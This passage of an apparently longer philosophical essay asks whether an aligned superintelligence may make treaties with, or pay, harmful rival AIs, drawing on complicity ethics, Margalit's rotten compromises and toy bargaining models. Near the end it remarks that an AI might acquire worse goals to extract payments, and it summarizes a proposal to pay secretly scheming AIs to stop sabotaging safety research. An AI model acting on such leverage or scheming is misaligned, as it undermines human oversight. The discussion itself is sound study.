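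Against the nearly invincible AI from the previous section, the aligned side is in roughly the teller's position. If it refused, everyone it acts for would almost certainly die, and the suffering would almost certainly happen anyway. The case is harder if each side has an even chance of winning. The aligned side then faces a 50% chance of losing everything, which is far more than a moderate risk. But it also has a 50% chance of stopping the rival, and the doctors whom Lepora and Millum excuse have no such power.

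The teller also differs from an equal in that he isn't threatening the robber. Two equally strong superintelligences are threatening each other with war, and both choose the treaty. Lepora and Goodin say that someone who compromises reluctantly and for good reasons has still made a choice. They treat responsibility as a matter of degree, so an aligned side at even odds might have a responsibility factor between 0 and 1. An aligned side with a 95% chance of winning would have very little excuse, though it might want peace to spare the people who would die in the fighting.

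Special duties make blame greater. A strong swimmer who ignores someone drowning may be to blame, but a lifeguard who does so is more to blame. A superintelligence acting for human values has a duty to protect the people it acts for, which gives it a reason to make peace. If those people also expect it to prevent suffering wherever it can, it has a further duty that gives it a reason to resist. The excuse of acting under threat might be weaker still if the aligned side's own designers had built the rival and made the sign error that reversed its goals, because that side would be partly responsible for the threat.

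Ignorance can excuse too, but only ignorance that the accomplice couldn't reasonably have avoided. Lepora and Goodin ask what she could have found out and how much effort she should have made. This is a demanding standard for a superintelligence. A human negotiator might not know whether a paperclip maximizer's workers can feel pain, but a superintelligence might be able to find out, and it would be to blame if it didn't try before signing.

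### Whether a justified concession is still wrong

An accomplice may have done the right thing even if they were responsible for their part and contributed a great deal. In July 1994, a cholera epidemic struck the 850,000 refugees at Goma in Zaire, and Lepora and Goodin put the deaths at more than 80,000 in ten days. Aid organizations could stay and strengthen the people who had committed genocide, or leave the refugees to die. Lepora and Goodin think giving medical help at the height of the epidemic was right. They also think the organizations were complicit in the abuse of the refugees, and should have refused to help whenever the harm from their complicity outweighed the benefit of their help.

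Lepora and Millum make the same point with Oskar Schindler, whose factories supplied the Nazi war effort and whose position allowed him to save more than 1,200 Jewish workers. Refusing complicity would have been a mistake. Henry Shue, in *Complicity and torture* (2017), agrees that contributing to a wrong without sharing its purpose can sometimes be right. But Gregory Mellema, in *Complicity and Moral Accountability* (2016), argues that contributing to another's wrongdoing is always blameworthy. If so, the aligned side would seem to bear some blame for any treaty that assists a harmful rival.

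Lepora and Goodin hold that a justified act of complicity is right on balance but still wrong in itself. They compare two choices, each with an overall value of +2. One produces 4 units of good and 2 of bad, and the other produces 1,002 of good and 1,000 of bad. They think anyone who sees no difference between these has missed something of great moral importance, which they call the "moral gravity" of the situation. Someone who makes the second choice has good reason for regret even if it was the best one available.

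A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, can reply that the two choices are equally good and that regret adds nothing. If a deal leads to less suffering than any alternative, signing it prevents suffering, so the aligned side should sign. Calling the deal wrong as well doesn't help it decide what to do. A consequentialist can also explain why the second choice feels worse. Its totals are larger, so the same percentage error changes its value more. If the bad is 1% greater than expected, the first choice is still worth 1.98, while the second is worth −8.

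The treaty with a harmful rival has the same weakness. In the example with even odds, a share of 0.59 for the aligned side is better than war if *d* is 9, but worse than war if *d* is really above 19. An aligned side that underestimated the harm by a little more than half would sign a treaty it should refuse. Both sides in this dispute have reason to worry about that risk, though neither has to treat it as a reason for guilt.

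The consequentialist reply assumes that the deal reduces suffering, but in the simplest version of the model it doesn't. Any deal that a risk-neutral rival accepts leaves it with at least as much as it could expect to hold after a war, so the rival does at least as much harm. When the aligned side's share is 0.59 and *d* is 9, the expected harm rises from 3.60 to 3.69. The deal is better than war only because the good the aligned side produces rises by more, from 0.40 to 0.59, so the aligned side's people benefit while the rival's victims suffer slightly more.

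Ceding to a harmful rival is harder to defend as a pure act of mercy when the aligned side also gains from the deal. Lepora and Millum say that profit does not justify a doctor's complicity in torture. The aligned side's gain is more respectable than a bribe because it consists of good lives, some of them lived by people who would otherwise have died in the war. If the war would cause terrible suffering, a deal may well reduce total suffering. It would also do so if the rival were risk-averse enough to settle for very little. In these cases the consequentialist has a much stronger argument.

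It also matters whether the people who benefit are the ones who would have suffered. Lepora and Millum imagine a state that is going to amputate a prisoner's hand as punishment. A surgeon who does it under anaesthetic is complicit, but the prisoner is better off than if an untrained official did it in the public square. If he asks her to do it, Lepora and Millum think her complicity is slight, because she is acting for his reasons and not the state's. He also seems to have little reason to blame her. Similarly, if a rival were certain to keep some minds in torment, and the aligned side could get them treated less cruelly by conceding something harmless, those minds would have no reason to complain about the concession.

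A division of galaxies isn't usually like this. The minds that suffer in a ceded galaxy are mostly different from the ones that would have suffered if the rival had won a war and taken other galaxies. The treaty may prevent almost as much misery as it assists, but that doesn't help the minds that suffer because of it. The aligned side can't ask for their consent either, since they don't exist when it signs. Someone who thinks that sparing one person can't cancel a wrong done to another will find Lepora and Goodin's description of the treaty more accurate than the consequentialist's. This argument won't persuade someone who thinks that only the total matters.

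The disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem to. Lepora and Millum say that even justified complicity should be kept to a minimum, and a consequentialist would agree because each reduction in the rival's territory prevents harm. Both would choose the deal that leaves the risk-neutral rival with 0.40, the least it would accept at even odds, since that equals its average after a war. They may disagree about what is owed after the treaty takes effect. If the aligned side has wronged the victims, it may owe them something, such as a continuing effort to buy their release, even when the same effort would do a little more good elsewhere.

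A reviewer in *Ethics & International Affairs* (2013) warned that some readers might find Lepora and Goodin's book too consequentialist. Lepora and Goodin do think a large enough benefit can justify complicity in almost anything. They therefore disagree with the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who thinks some compromises are rotten and that nobody should make them, whatever the gain.

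## Whether some bargains are forbidden whatever they gain

Margalit approves of most compromises. In *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace* (2005), his Tanner Lectures, he argues that people may give up a good deal of justice for a lasting peace. He imagines a state called Over-Dog that has conquered two provinces, Bread and Butter, from its neighbour Under-Dog. Many of Under-Dog's people live in Bread, under a harsh occupation. Butter is nearly empty, but it contains the country's most treasured cemetery and perhaps some natural gas. Over-Dog will return one province if Under-Dog gives up the other for good and stops claiming it even in school textbooks. Margalit thinks Under-Dog may take Bread, even though it has a just claim to both provinces, and must then keep its promise about Butter. But he thinks Under-Dog shouldn't sign a deal that returned Butter and left its people in Bread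 to their oppressors, because that compromise would be rotten.

Margalit defines a rotten compromise as an agreement that establishes or maintains a political order in which cruelty and humiliation are systematic and permanent. By cruelty he means wilfully causing pain and distress, and by humiliation he means treating humans as if they weren't human. He thinks morality governs how people should treat one another simply because they are human, so a regime that denies some people's humanity attacks morality itself as well as its victims.

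*On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, the book that grew out of the lectures, applies this to King Leopold II of Belgium. The introduction to its German edition, *Über Kompromisse* (2011), describes how France and the United States recognized his private rule over the Congo in return for trading advantages. His regime enslaved the population and killed half of it, between eight and ten million people. Margalit wants to judge other kinds of bad bargain case by case, such as the sale of Manhattan for goods worth 60 guilders and Russia's sale of Alaska for $7.2 million. Ceding too many galaxies to a harmless paperclip maximizer would be a bad bargain of this kind.

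### The terms and the partner

A compromise can be rotten because of its terms or because of the parties to it. Margalit's example of rotten terms is the American Constitution, whose framers he greatly admires. It allowed the import of slaves until at least 1808 and required states to return escaped slaves. In the lectures, his verdict depends on whether the framers could believe in good faith that the union would help to end slavery within a generation. He calls the time limit the "desert generation" test, after the Israelites who died in the wilderness before their children reached the Promised Land, and he thinks nobody may impose that sacrifice on a whole generation. He was blunter in a talk about the book, *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009), where he said that slavery was not a fly in the ointment but a cockroach in the soup, which ruins all of it.

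Margalit's example of a rotten partner is Hitler at Munich. In September 1938 the leaders of Britain, France and Italy agreed to let him have the Sudetenland, a strip of Czechoslovakia inhabited by ethnic Germans. Hitler promised to demand nothing more, but the following March his army seized the whole country. Margalit thinks the pact was rotten because Hitler was a "radical evil", meaning someone who tries to destroy the very idea of morality. He doesn't think the terms made it rotten. If Walther Rathenau, a respected statesman of Weimar Germany, had asked for the same land on behalf of the Germans living there, his argument might have been flawed, but it would have been a moral one. Margalit doesn't blame the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, for wanting peace, and he regards trusting a serial traitor as a political blunder, not a moral sin.

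### Four rivals

Margalit wrote about human governments, so applying his two tests to superintelligences takes some interpretation. The table gives a plausible reading of them for a treaty that permanently cedes territory.

| Rival | Terms | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer with machinery that feels nothing | Not rotten | Probably not rotten |
| Paperclip maximizer with suffering workers | Rotten if the workers count as humans do | Probably not rotten |
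| Distorted copy of human values | Depends on whether the misery is wilful | Probably not rotten |
| Reversed values | Rotten | Rotten |

A paperclip maximizer whose machinery feels nothing isn't cruel to anyone inside its territory. It is less clear what the partner test implies. David McCabe, reviewing the book for Commonweal, describes Hitler's Germany as excluding certain people from moral consideration entirely, and a paperclip maximizer excludes everyone. But it isn't trying to destroy the idea of morality. It would let humans keep their morality if that led to more paperclips, and it has no shared humanity with them to deny.

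A paperclip maximizer with suffering workers resembles a slaveholder, who wants cotton and inflicts pain to get it. Margalit treats slavery as a clear case of cruelty and humiliation, so on his view a bargain can be forbidden even if the pain isn't the goal. The workers might use only a billionth of the rival's capacity, which made their suffering nearly irrelevant to the bargaining calculation, but that wouldn't make the bargain acceptable. Margalit thinks slavery spoiled the whole Constitution, even though it was only one of many subjects the document covered.

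Margalit's account is hard to apply here because the workers aren't human. He bases morality on belonging to the human species, and defines humiliation as treating humans as nonhuman. Taken literally, his definition implies that the treaty would permit cruelty without humiliation, and so wouldn't be rotten. Few people who believed the workers were in agony would accept that. He could extend the definition to every being that can suffer, but then nearly every peace treaty might be rotten, because it helps to maintain a state that permits factory farming. He would need another reason to class the rival's workers with slaves rather than chickens. One possible reason is that some of the workers might be simulated people, or have minds enough like ours to understand what was happening to them.

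In the MisconfiguredMinds scenario, the AI fills its galaxies with depressed and anxious minds because it is wrong about what a happy mind is like. Such an AI would probably not be a rotten partner. John Gray's review in The New York Review of Books quotes Margalit's comparison of Stalin with Torquemada, the Spanish inquisitor. Margalit says both kept the idea of shared humanity, "albeit perversely", whereas Hitler rejected it. An AI that tries and fails to make minds happy has kept at least as much of morality as Torquemada did.

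Its treaty might also permit the terms, because the AI doesn't wilfully cause distress. This seems too lenient, since the AI's creatures would suffer as much and as long as an ordinary tyrant's victims. The aligned side could explain the mistake, and if the AI understood and carried on, the harm would begin to look wilful. An AI that had learned from human history to approve of cruel punishments would be easier to judge, because it would intend the pain.

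A reversed AI fails both tests. Its regime would be as cruel as the AI could make it, and its goal is the exact opposite of what humans value. It wouldn't matter that a cosmic ray had caused the reversal, because Margalit said in his talk that he uses "evil" for behaviour, not character. He also wondered whether anyone can coherently do something because it is evil, and remarked that even Lucifer rebelled because he wanted to rebel. An AI that minimizes V comes closer than Lucifer to doing things because they are evil.

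The partner test matters most when a treaty's terms are harmless. Under it, swapping two barren planets would be fine with a paperclip maximizer but rotten with a reversed AI. However, if the two sides' goals are exactly opposite, no treaty can benefit both, so a prohibition would rule out nothing. A prohibition would have more effect with a rival that was spiteful or only partly reversed, since such a rival might offer something worth having.

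### What counts as maintaining a regime

In a book review for *International Affairs*, Hoover (2010) objects that Margalit takes most of his examples from the Second World War, about which people have already made up their minds. These examples make it look easy to tell whether a compromise will create or maintain an inhuman regime. Hoover wanted harder cases, such as peace talks between Uganda's government and rebels, or negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme.

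A treaty between superintelligences would be harder still. The aligned side might cede a galaxy to a paperclip maximizer that uses painless machinery, and a million years later the maximizer might discover that suffering workers are more efficient. Under Margalit's good-faith standard, the aligned side would be excused if the best judgment available when it signed was that this wouldn't happen. The standard is less helpful if the aligned side thinks there is a 5% chance of this, because Margalit doesn't say how likely a regime must be to become inhuman before a treaty with it is rotten.

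McCabe raises a different problem with the word "maintain". Margalit says that negotiating with a government can make it more legitimate, which presumably helps it to survive. If that is enough to maintain a regime, Margalit's rule would prohibit any agreement with an inhuman one. But Margalit thinks Britain was right to join Stalin against Hitler in 1941, although he regards Stalin's regime as inhuman. McCabe suggests that the real rule may be to make no agreement with an inhuman regime unless the agreement helps to fight a worse one.

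Margalit bases his defence of the alliance on the kind of evil involved, not the number of victims. He grants that by the time war broke out Stalin had killed far more people than Hitler, including some six million in the famine of 1932–33. He argues that Churchill was still right to ally with Stalin, because only Hitler was attacking morality itself. McCabe doubts that this distinction matters that much. He asks whether murdering Jews in the belief that they fall outside morality is really much worse than murdering harmless members of the bourgeoisie as obstacles to revolution. Gray supports the alliance but thinks communism was radically evil too, because Lenin denied moral standing to whole classes of people, such as priests and kulaks (better-off peasants). He thinks Churchill chose the lesser of two radical evils.

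The dispute matters for a superintelligence with a distorted copy of human values. Suppose it cared about most minds but ignored some group that it wrongly believed couldn't feel. Margalit could say that, like Stalin, it had kept a perverse version of morality. Gray could answer that, like Lenin, it had placed part of the population outside morality. The excluded minds would be treated the same whoever was right. This is a good reason to put more weight on the terms of a treaty than on the partner, since the terms determine what happens to those minds.

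Margalit judges the terms of an agreement very strictly, as his verdict on Yalta shows. When the Allies met there in 1945, Soviet troops had already occupied Poland, and according to Gray nothing the Allies did could have changed that. Margalit still calls the agreement rotten because it accepted Stalin's rule over Eastern Europe. It also led to the forced return of more than two million people to the Soviet Union, including soldiers whom the Germans had captured.

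If Margalit is right, a weak aligned side can't excuse a treaty on the grounds that the rival would have conquered the galaxies anyway. Lepora and Goodin's grading of blame gives that fact more weight. The aligned side might stop fighting without conceding that the rival had any right to its territory, which would at least avoid endorsing the regime. This may not matter as much as it did in 1945, when other governments and the peoples of Eastern Europe were watching. If there were only two superintelligences and nobody else to persuade, the rival might not care whether anyone recognized its right to the territory.

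### When the victims would want the treaty

Margalit states the prohibition more strongly in some places than in others. In the introduction to the German edition, he says that rotten compromises are never justified, though they may be excusable, and that avoiding them "at any price" should be taken quite literally. But in the lectures he admits that "come what may" is an overstatement, and says a rotten compromise could be justified only if it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. Asked at a talk about inhuman regimes with nuclear weapons, he said a deal might be acceptable if the regime was coercing the other side, but that he had no general recipe.

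The exception in the lectures is narrower than it sounds because, as noted earlier, a treaty with a risk-neutral rival doesn't reduce the harm the rival can be expected to do. Margalit also doesn't allow the aligned side's people to gain happiness through somebody else's torment. On his view the aligned side should refuse the treaty, unless the war itself would be cruel enough to make refusing worse.

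Suppose instead that the rival is cautious. War would again destroy a fifth of everything, with even odds and *d* at 9, but the rival would accept 0.2 for certain. The treaty would then halve the expected harm, from 3.6 to 1.8, and the aligned side would value the result at −1, instead of −3.2 under war. This is still worse than an empty universe. The lectures would allow the treaty if doubling the cruelty makes an outcome much worse, but an absolute prohibition would rule it out regardless.

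The absolute prohibition would then work against the beings it should protect. Most potential victims don't exist yet and can't give an opinion, but someone who knew only that she might be one of them would surely prefer the treaty, since it halves the territory in which she could be tormented. If the rival intended to torture its prisoners after winning, the people alive now would prefer the treaty too. They could ask the aligned side to sign, and it would have to refuse on principle.

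### Jim and the prisoners

The philosopher Bernard Williams describes a well-known case of someone in this position in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism For and Against*. Jim, visiting a foreign country, comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty people as a warning to protesters. The captain offers him a guest's privilege. If Jim shoots one of the prisoners himself, the others will go free. If he refuses, a man named Pedro will shoot all twenty. In the passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *A Good Deed* (2011), the prisoners and the other villagers beg Jim to accept.

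Utilitarians think Jim should obviously shoot. Williams objected to "obviously" because he thought it ignored the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. People also have commitments that make them who they are. Williams, quoted in a handout for MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, calls it absurd to expect someone to drop these commitments whenever other people's projects change the utilitarian sums, because doing so would alienate him from his own actions. This is a reason for Jim to find the choice terrible, but it isn't clearly a reason to let nineteen more people die when all of them are asking him to shoot.

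Signing a treaty is easier to justify than what Jim has to do in that the aligned side would only give the rival the means to do harm, whereas Jim would have to kill a man himself. But it is harder to justify in that the man Jim shoots would have died anyway, so Jim's accepting the offer makes nobody worse off. The victims in a ceded galaxy would mostly never have existed without the treaty, so they have a complaint that Jim's victim lacks.

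It is also odd for a representative to insist on its own integrity. Jim risks only his own peace of mind by shooting. If the aligned side refuses to sign, it preserves its integrity at the expense of the people it was built to serve. But if most of those people would rather risk death than help establish a torturer's empire, refusing would respect their integrity. It would then matter what they thought before the crisis, and the aligned side would have to decide how to treat those who disagreed.

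### Being known never to sign

A prohibition can also be useful because of how others respond to it. Margalit describes a familiar bargaining tactic where one side commits to a demand so firmly that the other has to give way. Anwar Sadat did something like this in 1977, when he told the Israeli parliament that Egypt's land was holy and not open to bargaining. Margalit thinks the gamble succeeded but was dangerous, because such a commitment is so hard to withdraw that it can lead to war.

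An aligned side known never to sign a rotten treaty would be a poor target for threats. A paperclip maximizer has no use for suffering except as a way to get concessions. If it knew that threatening to torture minds would gain it nothing, it would do better to spend its resources on paperclips. The rival would have to know about the commitment, and believe it, before making its threats. If the rival had meanwhile committed itself to carrying out its threats regardless, the result could be disastrous.

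A rival that wants suffering for its own sake would not be deterred and would simply fight. In the linear model, the most the aligned side can gain from any treaty with a risk-neutral rival that cares only about its own holdings is *c*, the fraction of resources that war would destroy, however large *d* is. When war would destroy a fifth of everything, a policy of never signing therefore loses at most 0.2, which is little compared with a war valued at −3.2. If the rival is cautious and would settle for 0.2 of the resources, the policy loses 2.2, and 1.8 of that is extra harm to victims. The prohibition therefore loses little unless a treaty would help the victims.

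The law might impose a similar policy without anyone choosing it. Margalit notes that international law treats treaties based on genocide, torture or slavery as void. If the aligned side held the same view, a rival would expect it to break any such treaty as soon as it was strong enough. The rival would have no reason to sign, so the aligned side couldn't make the deal even when the victims wanted it to.

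Firm prohibitions might also make other negotiations easier. Margalit suggests people who refuse to compromise on a few things may be more flexible about everything else. But he also thinks they may refuse harmless compromises for fear of a slippery slope, and he doesn't know which tendency is stronger.

### A prohibition with a limit

Deontologists think some acts can be wrong even when they would have the best results, but they disagree about whether constraints on such acts can ever be overridden. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, contrast the traditional Roman Catholic view that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person with the view that a constraint can be overridden to avoid a catastrophe. Rawling, in *Deontology*, calls a constraint that can be overridden in this way a threshold constraint. Cook argues that a theory with thresholds is still properly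 deontological. The exception in Margalit's lectures makes his prohibition an unusual threshold constraint, since it can be overridden only to prevent much worse cruelty, not to gain any amount of happiness.

A fixed threshold is hard to set when the stakes are galaxies. If the aligned side could sign a rotten treaty whenever that would spare at least a million victims, the prohibition would almost never apply. A galaxy can hold 10²¹ people, so even a tiny change in the border would affect far more than a million. A ratio would work better. For example, the aligned side could sign only if refusing would lead to at least twice as much cruelty as signing.

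This produces a strange result at the boundary. In the earlier example, the rival would hold an average of 0.4 after a war, so the aligned side could sign if the rival asked for 0.20 but would have to fight if it asked for 0.21. The treaty at 0.21 is worth −1.1 and the war −3.2, a difference of about twice the value of everything the aligned side could build with the whole universe to itself. Defenders can reply that the line is blurry and that any rule has awkward cases near its edge, but blurring the line doesn't reduce the loss near it. A consequentialist would sign both treaties.

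A rival can also exploit a threshold. If it knows that the aligned side will sign a rotten treaty only to prevent twice as much cruelty, it can threaten to torture its prisoners enough to meet that threshold. An absolute prohibition gives it no such incentive. The aligned side could keep a threshold and still resist this tactic by ignoring any cruelty that the rival would commit only to influence the aligned side's decision. It would then have to work out what the rival would have done if there had been nobody to threaten.

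## Paying the rival to make something harmless

The aligned side risks war if it refuses a treaty with a harmful rival, but if it signs one, it hands over territory where the rival will do harm. It could instead compensate the rival for making something harmless. The animal welfarists in Tomasik's wildlife example made the ecologists an offer of roughly this kind. The substitute must be something the rival values almost as much as its first choice and humans consider no worse than empty space.

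### What a substitute costs

The following calculation extends the earlier model and is likewise only an illustration. Suppose the rival holds a share *r* of the resources. Its substitution cost *k* is the fraction of its own value that it loses by making the harmless thing instead of what it wants most, so a unit of the substitute is worth 1 − *k* to it. To be as well off as before, it needs *r*/(1 − *k*) units, and the aligned side has to pay it an extra

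*rk*/(1 − *k*).

If the rival holds half of everything and loses a tenth of its value by switching, the payment is about 0.056 of the total. If *d* is 1, this removes a harm of 0.5. For the aligned side, the total value rises from zero (0.5 from its own half and −0.5 from the rival's) to 0.444, since it keeps 0.444 and the rest is worth nothing.

In general, the aligned side gives up *k*/(1 − *k*) to convert each unit of the rival's territory, which prevents *d* of harm. It gains if *d* is greater than *k*/(1 − *k*).

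| Substitution cost *k* | Payment to a rival that holds 0.5 | Payment is worthwhile if *d* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 9 |

The last payment is nine times what the aligned side owns, so even if the aligned side spent everything, it could convert only a ninth of the rival's territory.

A substitute with a low *k* makes a big difference to the most pessimistic results of the earlier model. With even odds, a war that destroys a fifth of everything and a *d* of 9, every deal that both sides preferred to war was worse than an empty universe. The rival expects 0.4 from that war. If *k* is 0.1, it would accept 0.444 on condition that it makes only the substitute, which leaves the aligned side with up to 0.556 and no harm. Even an aligned side with a 5% chance of winning could keep up to 0.156, whereas its best deal without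 the substitute was worth −6.6.

These figures assume that the rival settles for the least it would accept. Nash's solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over war, is much worse for the aligned side. In the example with even odds, if the rival takes the whole universe and makes only the substitute, it gains 0.5 over war and the aligned side gains 3.2, for a product of 1.6. If the aligned side keeps a tenth of the universe, the gains are 0.41 and 3.3, and the product falls to about 1.35. The Nash solution therefore gives the rival the whole universe. The aligned side is still better off than under the Nash deal without a substitute, which was worth −3.1 to it. The worse the harm is for the aligned side, the more the rival can demand in return for leaving it out.

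The aligned side might reasonably decide to cover only the rival's costs. Even that rewards bad goals, since a harmful rival that held half of everything ends up with 0.556 of it, while a harmless one stays at 0.5. An AI that foresaw such payments might have a reason to acquire worse goals before negotiations began.

The condition of harmlessness also has to apply to everything the rival owns. If it covered only the few galaxies that the aligned side hands over, the rival could put there whatever harmless things it was already going to make and use the rest as before. Once the rival has 0.556, it could go back to its first choice and get 0.556 of value instead of 0.5. This gain from cheating equals the payment, so a substitute that requires a smaller payment is also easier to enforce. The aligned side could reduce the temptation by paying in instalments and stopping if it found that the rival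 had cheated.

If the rival keeps its word, the aligned side no longer contributes to anyone's suffering. The original concession is then merely wasted, and so are the extra galaxies given in exchange for the change.

### Workers that don't suffer

A paperclip maximizer with suffering workers should be the easiest harmful rival to compensate, because it loses only some efficiency by switching to painless ones. Suppose its workers use a billionth of its resources and painless workers would use 50% more. A rival with 10 billion galaxies would then want five more galaxies to make the switch. In return, the aligned side would eliminate ten galaxies' worth of suffering.

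The size of the workforce doesn't affect this choice. If the workers took up a thousandth of the rival's resources, the payment and the misery would both be a million times larger. The choice depends on how bad a miserable galaxy is compared with how much extra room painless workers need. Someone who thinks misery is as bad as happiness is good should pay as long as painless workers need less than twice the room, and someone who thinks misery is 100 times as bad should pay even if they need many times the room.

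The aligned side might not have to give up any galaxies. It could design workers that feel no pain but perform just as well, and give the rival the plans. The rival might suspect a hidden flaw, though, and insist on testing the design first.

Tomasik describes a smaller version of this bargain. A robotics company trains its robots with an extremely effective algorithm that makes them suffer, and robot welfarists campaign for a ban. After a long legislative fight, the two sides agree that the company may use the algorithm only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need. The company gives up the uses where pain is easiest to replace and keeps the most crucial ones. An aligned side could likewise start by paying its rival to prevent the suffering that the rival would give up for the least, and stop when preventing more would take a larger payment than it was worth.

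Forethought is optimistic about such trades. Even if most people care little about digital minds, the few who do care could trade for considerable improvements in those minds' welfare, provided everyone else gives up little. A paperclip maximizer is an extreme case of not caring, so the same reasoning should apply to it.

### When the harm belongs to the goal

Distorted values are harder to predict. If the AI makes depressed minds by mistake and would recognize the error once someone explained it, the aligned side need not offer anything for the correction, and the AI might even give something in return for the advice. If its standard of happiness is distorted, it will see healthy minds as defective, and the aligned side will have to find out how strongly it objects to the change.

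The answer can vary widely among deep ecologists. Tomasik suggests that some of them may want only the spectacle of wildlife. They might be satisfied with lifelike robot animals that switch off their conscious suffering when a predator eats them, or with a simulation of Earth's original wildlife that skips the computations for pain. For these ecologists *k* is small. But Tomasik also quotes Ned Hettinger, who thinks that respect for nature "includes painful killings for the purpose of life support". A robot gazelle that feels no pain would lack part of what Hettinger respects. It might be hard to tell the two kinds of ecologist apart before offering them a painless substitute.

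Some goals may also be hard to trade for resources. Tomasik notes that offering people money to violate a sacred value, such as keeping holy land, tends to make them less willing to compromise, but that they are more willing to trade one sacred value for another. An AI that learned its values from people might share this attitude, in which case a concession on something else it held sacred would work better than any number of extra galaxies.

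Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) is about an attempt to pay in that way. A human starship meets crystalline aliens whom the crew call the Babyeaters. In the opening part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, the crew learn that these aliens have about a hundred children each and eat nearly all of them. The children are sentient, have full-sized brains, can talk, and protest while the adults eat them.

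The practice began among the Babyeaters' ancestors, who kept their young together in pens and couldn't grow enough food for all of them. Tribes that thinned out their young did better, and they punished parents who spared their own. Honour and friendship later evolved from the same emotions, and the aliens' word for "good" means "to eat children". Once they had the technology, they could have changed themselves to have only one child each, but they decided against it because they had come to see the sacrifice as the central truth of life. A by-product can therefore turn into a goal that persists even after its original cause is removed.

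In the fifth part, *Three Worlds Decide*, a third and far more advanced species, the Superhappies, proposes a settlement. They would alter the Babyeaters' young so that they didn't become sentient until after the age at which adults eat them, though the young could still run, scream and make simple objections. In compensation, the Superhappies and the humans would both have extra infants and eat most of them just before they became sentient. This would make two other civilizations better by Babyeater standards, since both would adopt a practice the Babyeaters hold sacred, without any transfer of territory.

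The Superhappies expect the Babyeaters to refuse, and plan to impose the change by force. The Babyeaters do refuse. The story doesn't specify their substitution cost, but it might be high, because they admire parents who overcome their love for a child, and eating a body without a mind may be no sacrifice. One commenter on *Three Worlds Decide* objected that fair-minded Babyeaters would not have proposed this settlement if they had been the stronger side.

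The Superhappies can't bear pain, so they also require humans to give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. In return, they offer to acquire a sense of humour and learn to make art that humans like. The ship's pilot refuses outright. The ship's leader, Akon, points out that the Superhappies have offered humans more than the crew had thought of offering the Babyeaters. The crew's best plan had been to alter the children and sterilize or imprison the adults, with no compensation. An aligned side that asks a rival to give up something terrible may itself be asked to give up something it considers part of being human.

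### Why a reversed rival has no price

A reversed AI maximizes −V, so anything that humans consider no worse than empty space has zero or negative value to it. Its *k* is therefore at least 1, and the formula gives no finite payment, since no number of empty galaxies is worth as much to it as one galaxy of torment.

Giving galaxies to the rival in exchange for milder harm doesn't work either. Suppose the rival agrees to make something half as bad per unit. The product is then half as valuable to the rival, so it needs twice the territory to be as well off. Twice the territory at half the harm per unit does the same total harm as before, and the aligned side has fewer galaxies.

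Not all spiteful rivals are like this. One that wants to frustrate others' plans might accept the aligned side leaving some of its own galaxies empty. The aligned side would lose the good it could have done there, but nobody would suffer. If a vengeful rival makes paperclips until someone wrongs it, the aligned side doesn't have to give it anything as long as nobody wrongs it.

### Hybrid goods and similar values

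A harmless substitute is worth nothing to the aligned side, so it would be better to find something both sides value. Forethought calls this a hybrid good, and calls two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, hedonists care about bliss, while other people might care mainly about wisdom. Instead of dividing the galaxies, they could create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. If each group thought this society 90% as good as its own ideal, each would get 90% of what it wanted, compared with 50% from an even split.

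A hybrid can make it worthwhile to pay even a rival whose goals are worthless. If each unit of the substitute is worth *h* to the aligned side, that side gains whenever *h* is greater than *k*, even when *d* is 0. But a paperclip maximizer wants nearly all its matter made into paperclips, so a hybrid with much value to humans would probably contain too few paperclips to interest it.

A near miss may not do better, even though it already wants minds. Forethought warns of a "narcissism of small differences", the problem that kept the two believers in different gods from trading. Even two classical utilitarians, who both want as much happiness as possible, could disagree about which experiences are best and which sizes and types of brain produce them most efficiently. Each might think the other's ideal future had lost most of its value.

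Technology makes this worse. Forethought points out that people with different theories of wellbeing now agree on much, such as the value of good health, because health helps with nearly everything. As they get better at producing exactly what they want, their ideal lives diverge. A life optimized for pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left to satisfy, and people who think wellbeing means having your preferences satisfied might find it worse and worse. The same could happen with two superintelligences, since they would be very good at producing exactly what they want.

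Near misses still aren't quite the hardest partners, because no finite amount of compensation would be enough for a reversed AI. The warning is also about hybrids, and the aligned side can settle for less. It only needs the near miss to make minds that aren't miserable, not minds that humans would consider ideal. If a mind can go wrong in many ways, one defect may cause most of its misery, and the AI might not care much about that defect. It might then accept the repaired mind at almost full value, even though it would regard the human ideal as nearly worthless. But if the defect is the very feature it values, *k* will be close to 1. A near miss could therefore require almost as little compensation as a paperclip maximizer or almost as much as a reversed AI, and we can't tell which from its similarity to humans.

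The aligned side also has less reason to pay when the harm is mild. If the near miss makes unhappy minds that are a quarter as bad as happy ones are good (*d* = 0.25), a payment is worthwhile only if *k* is below 0.2. Against a rival with a *d* of 9, it is worthwhile up to a *k* of 0.9. The aligned side could therefore decide to leave a mildly unhappy empire alone because paying for the change would mean giving up good lives that outweigh the misery. Someone who thinks that happiness elsewhere can't make up for misery would reject that calculation and pay.

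### Limits on what the rival may buy

Proposals for bargaining with misaligned AIs in the near future already rule out some payments. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes deals with AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but have less than about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control of the future. Humans would pay such an AI to reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research or report security flaws. The money would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, and the AI could spend it as it liked "as long as it isn't harmful". The foundation might buy it computing time to think about its values, donate to a cause it favours or, much later, launch space probes for it.

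Redwood Research considers some requests impossible to grant, because they either take too many resources or are fundamentally incompatible with human values. It doesn't require the AI to be easily satisfied, and says the most important thing is that the AI doesn't want humans to do anything they find "deeply abhorrent". It guesses that what AIs might plausibly want is mostly unrelated to human values rather than opposed to them, so the resources required will usually matter more than any conflict with those values.

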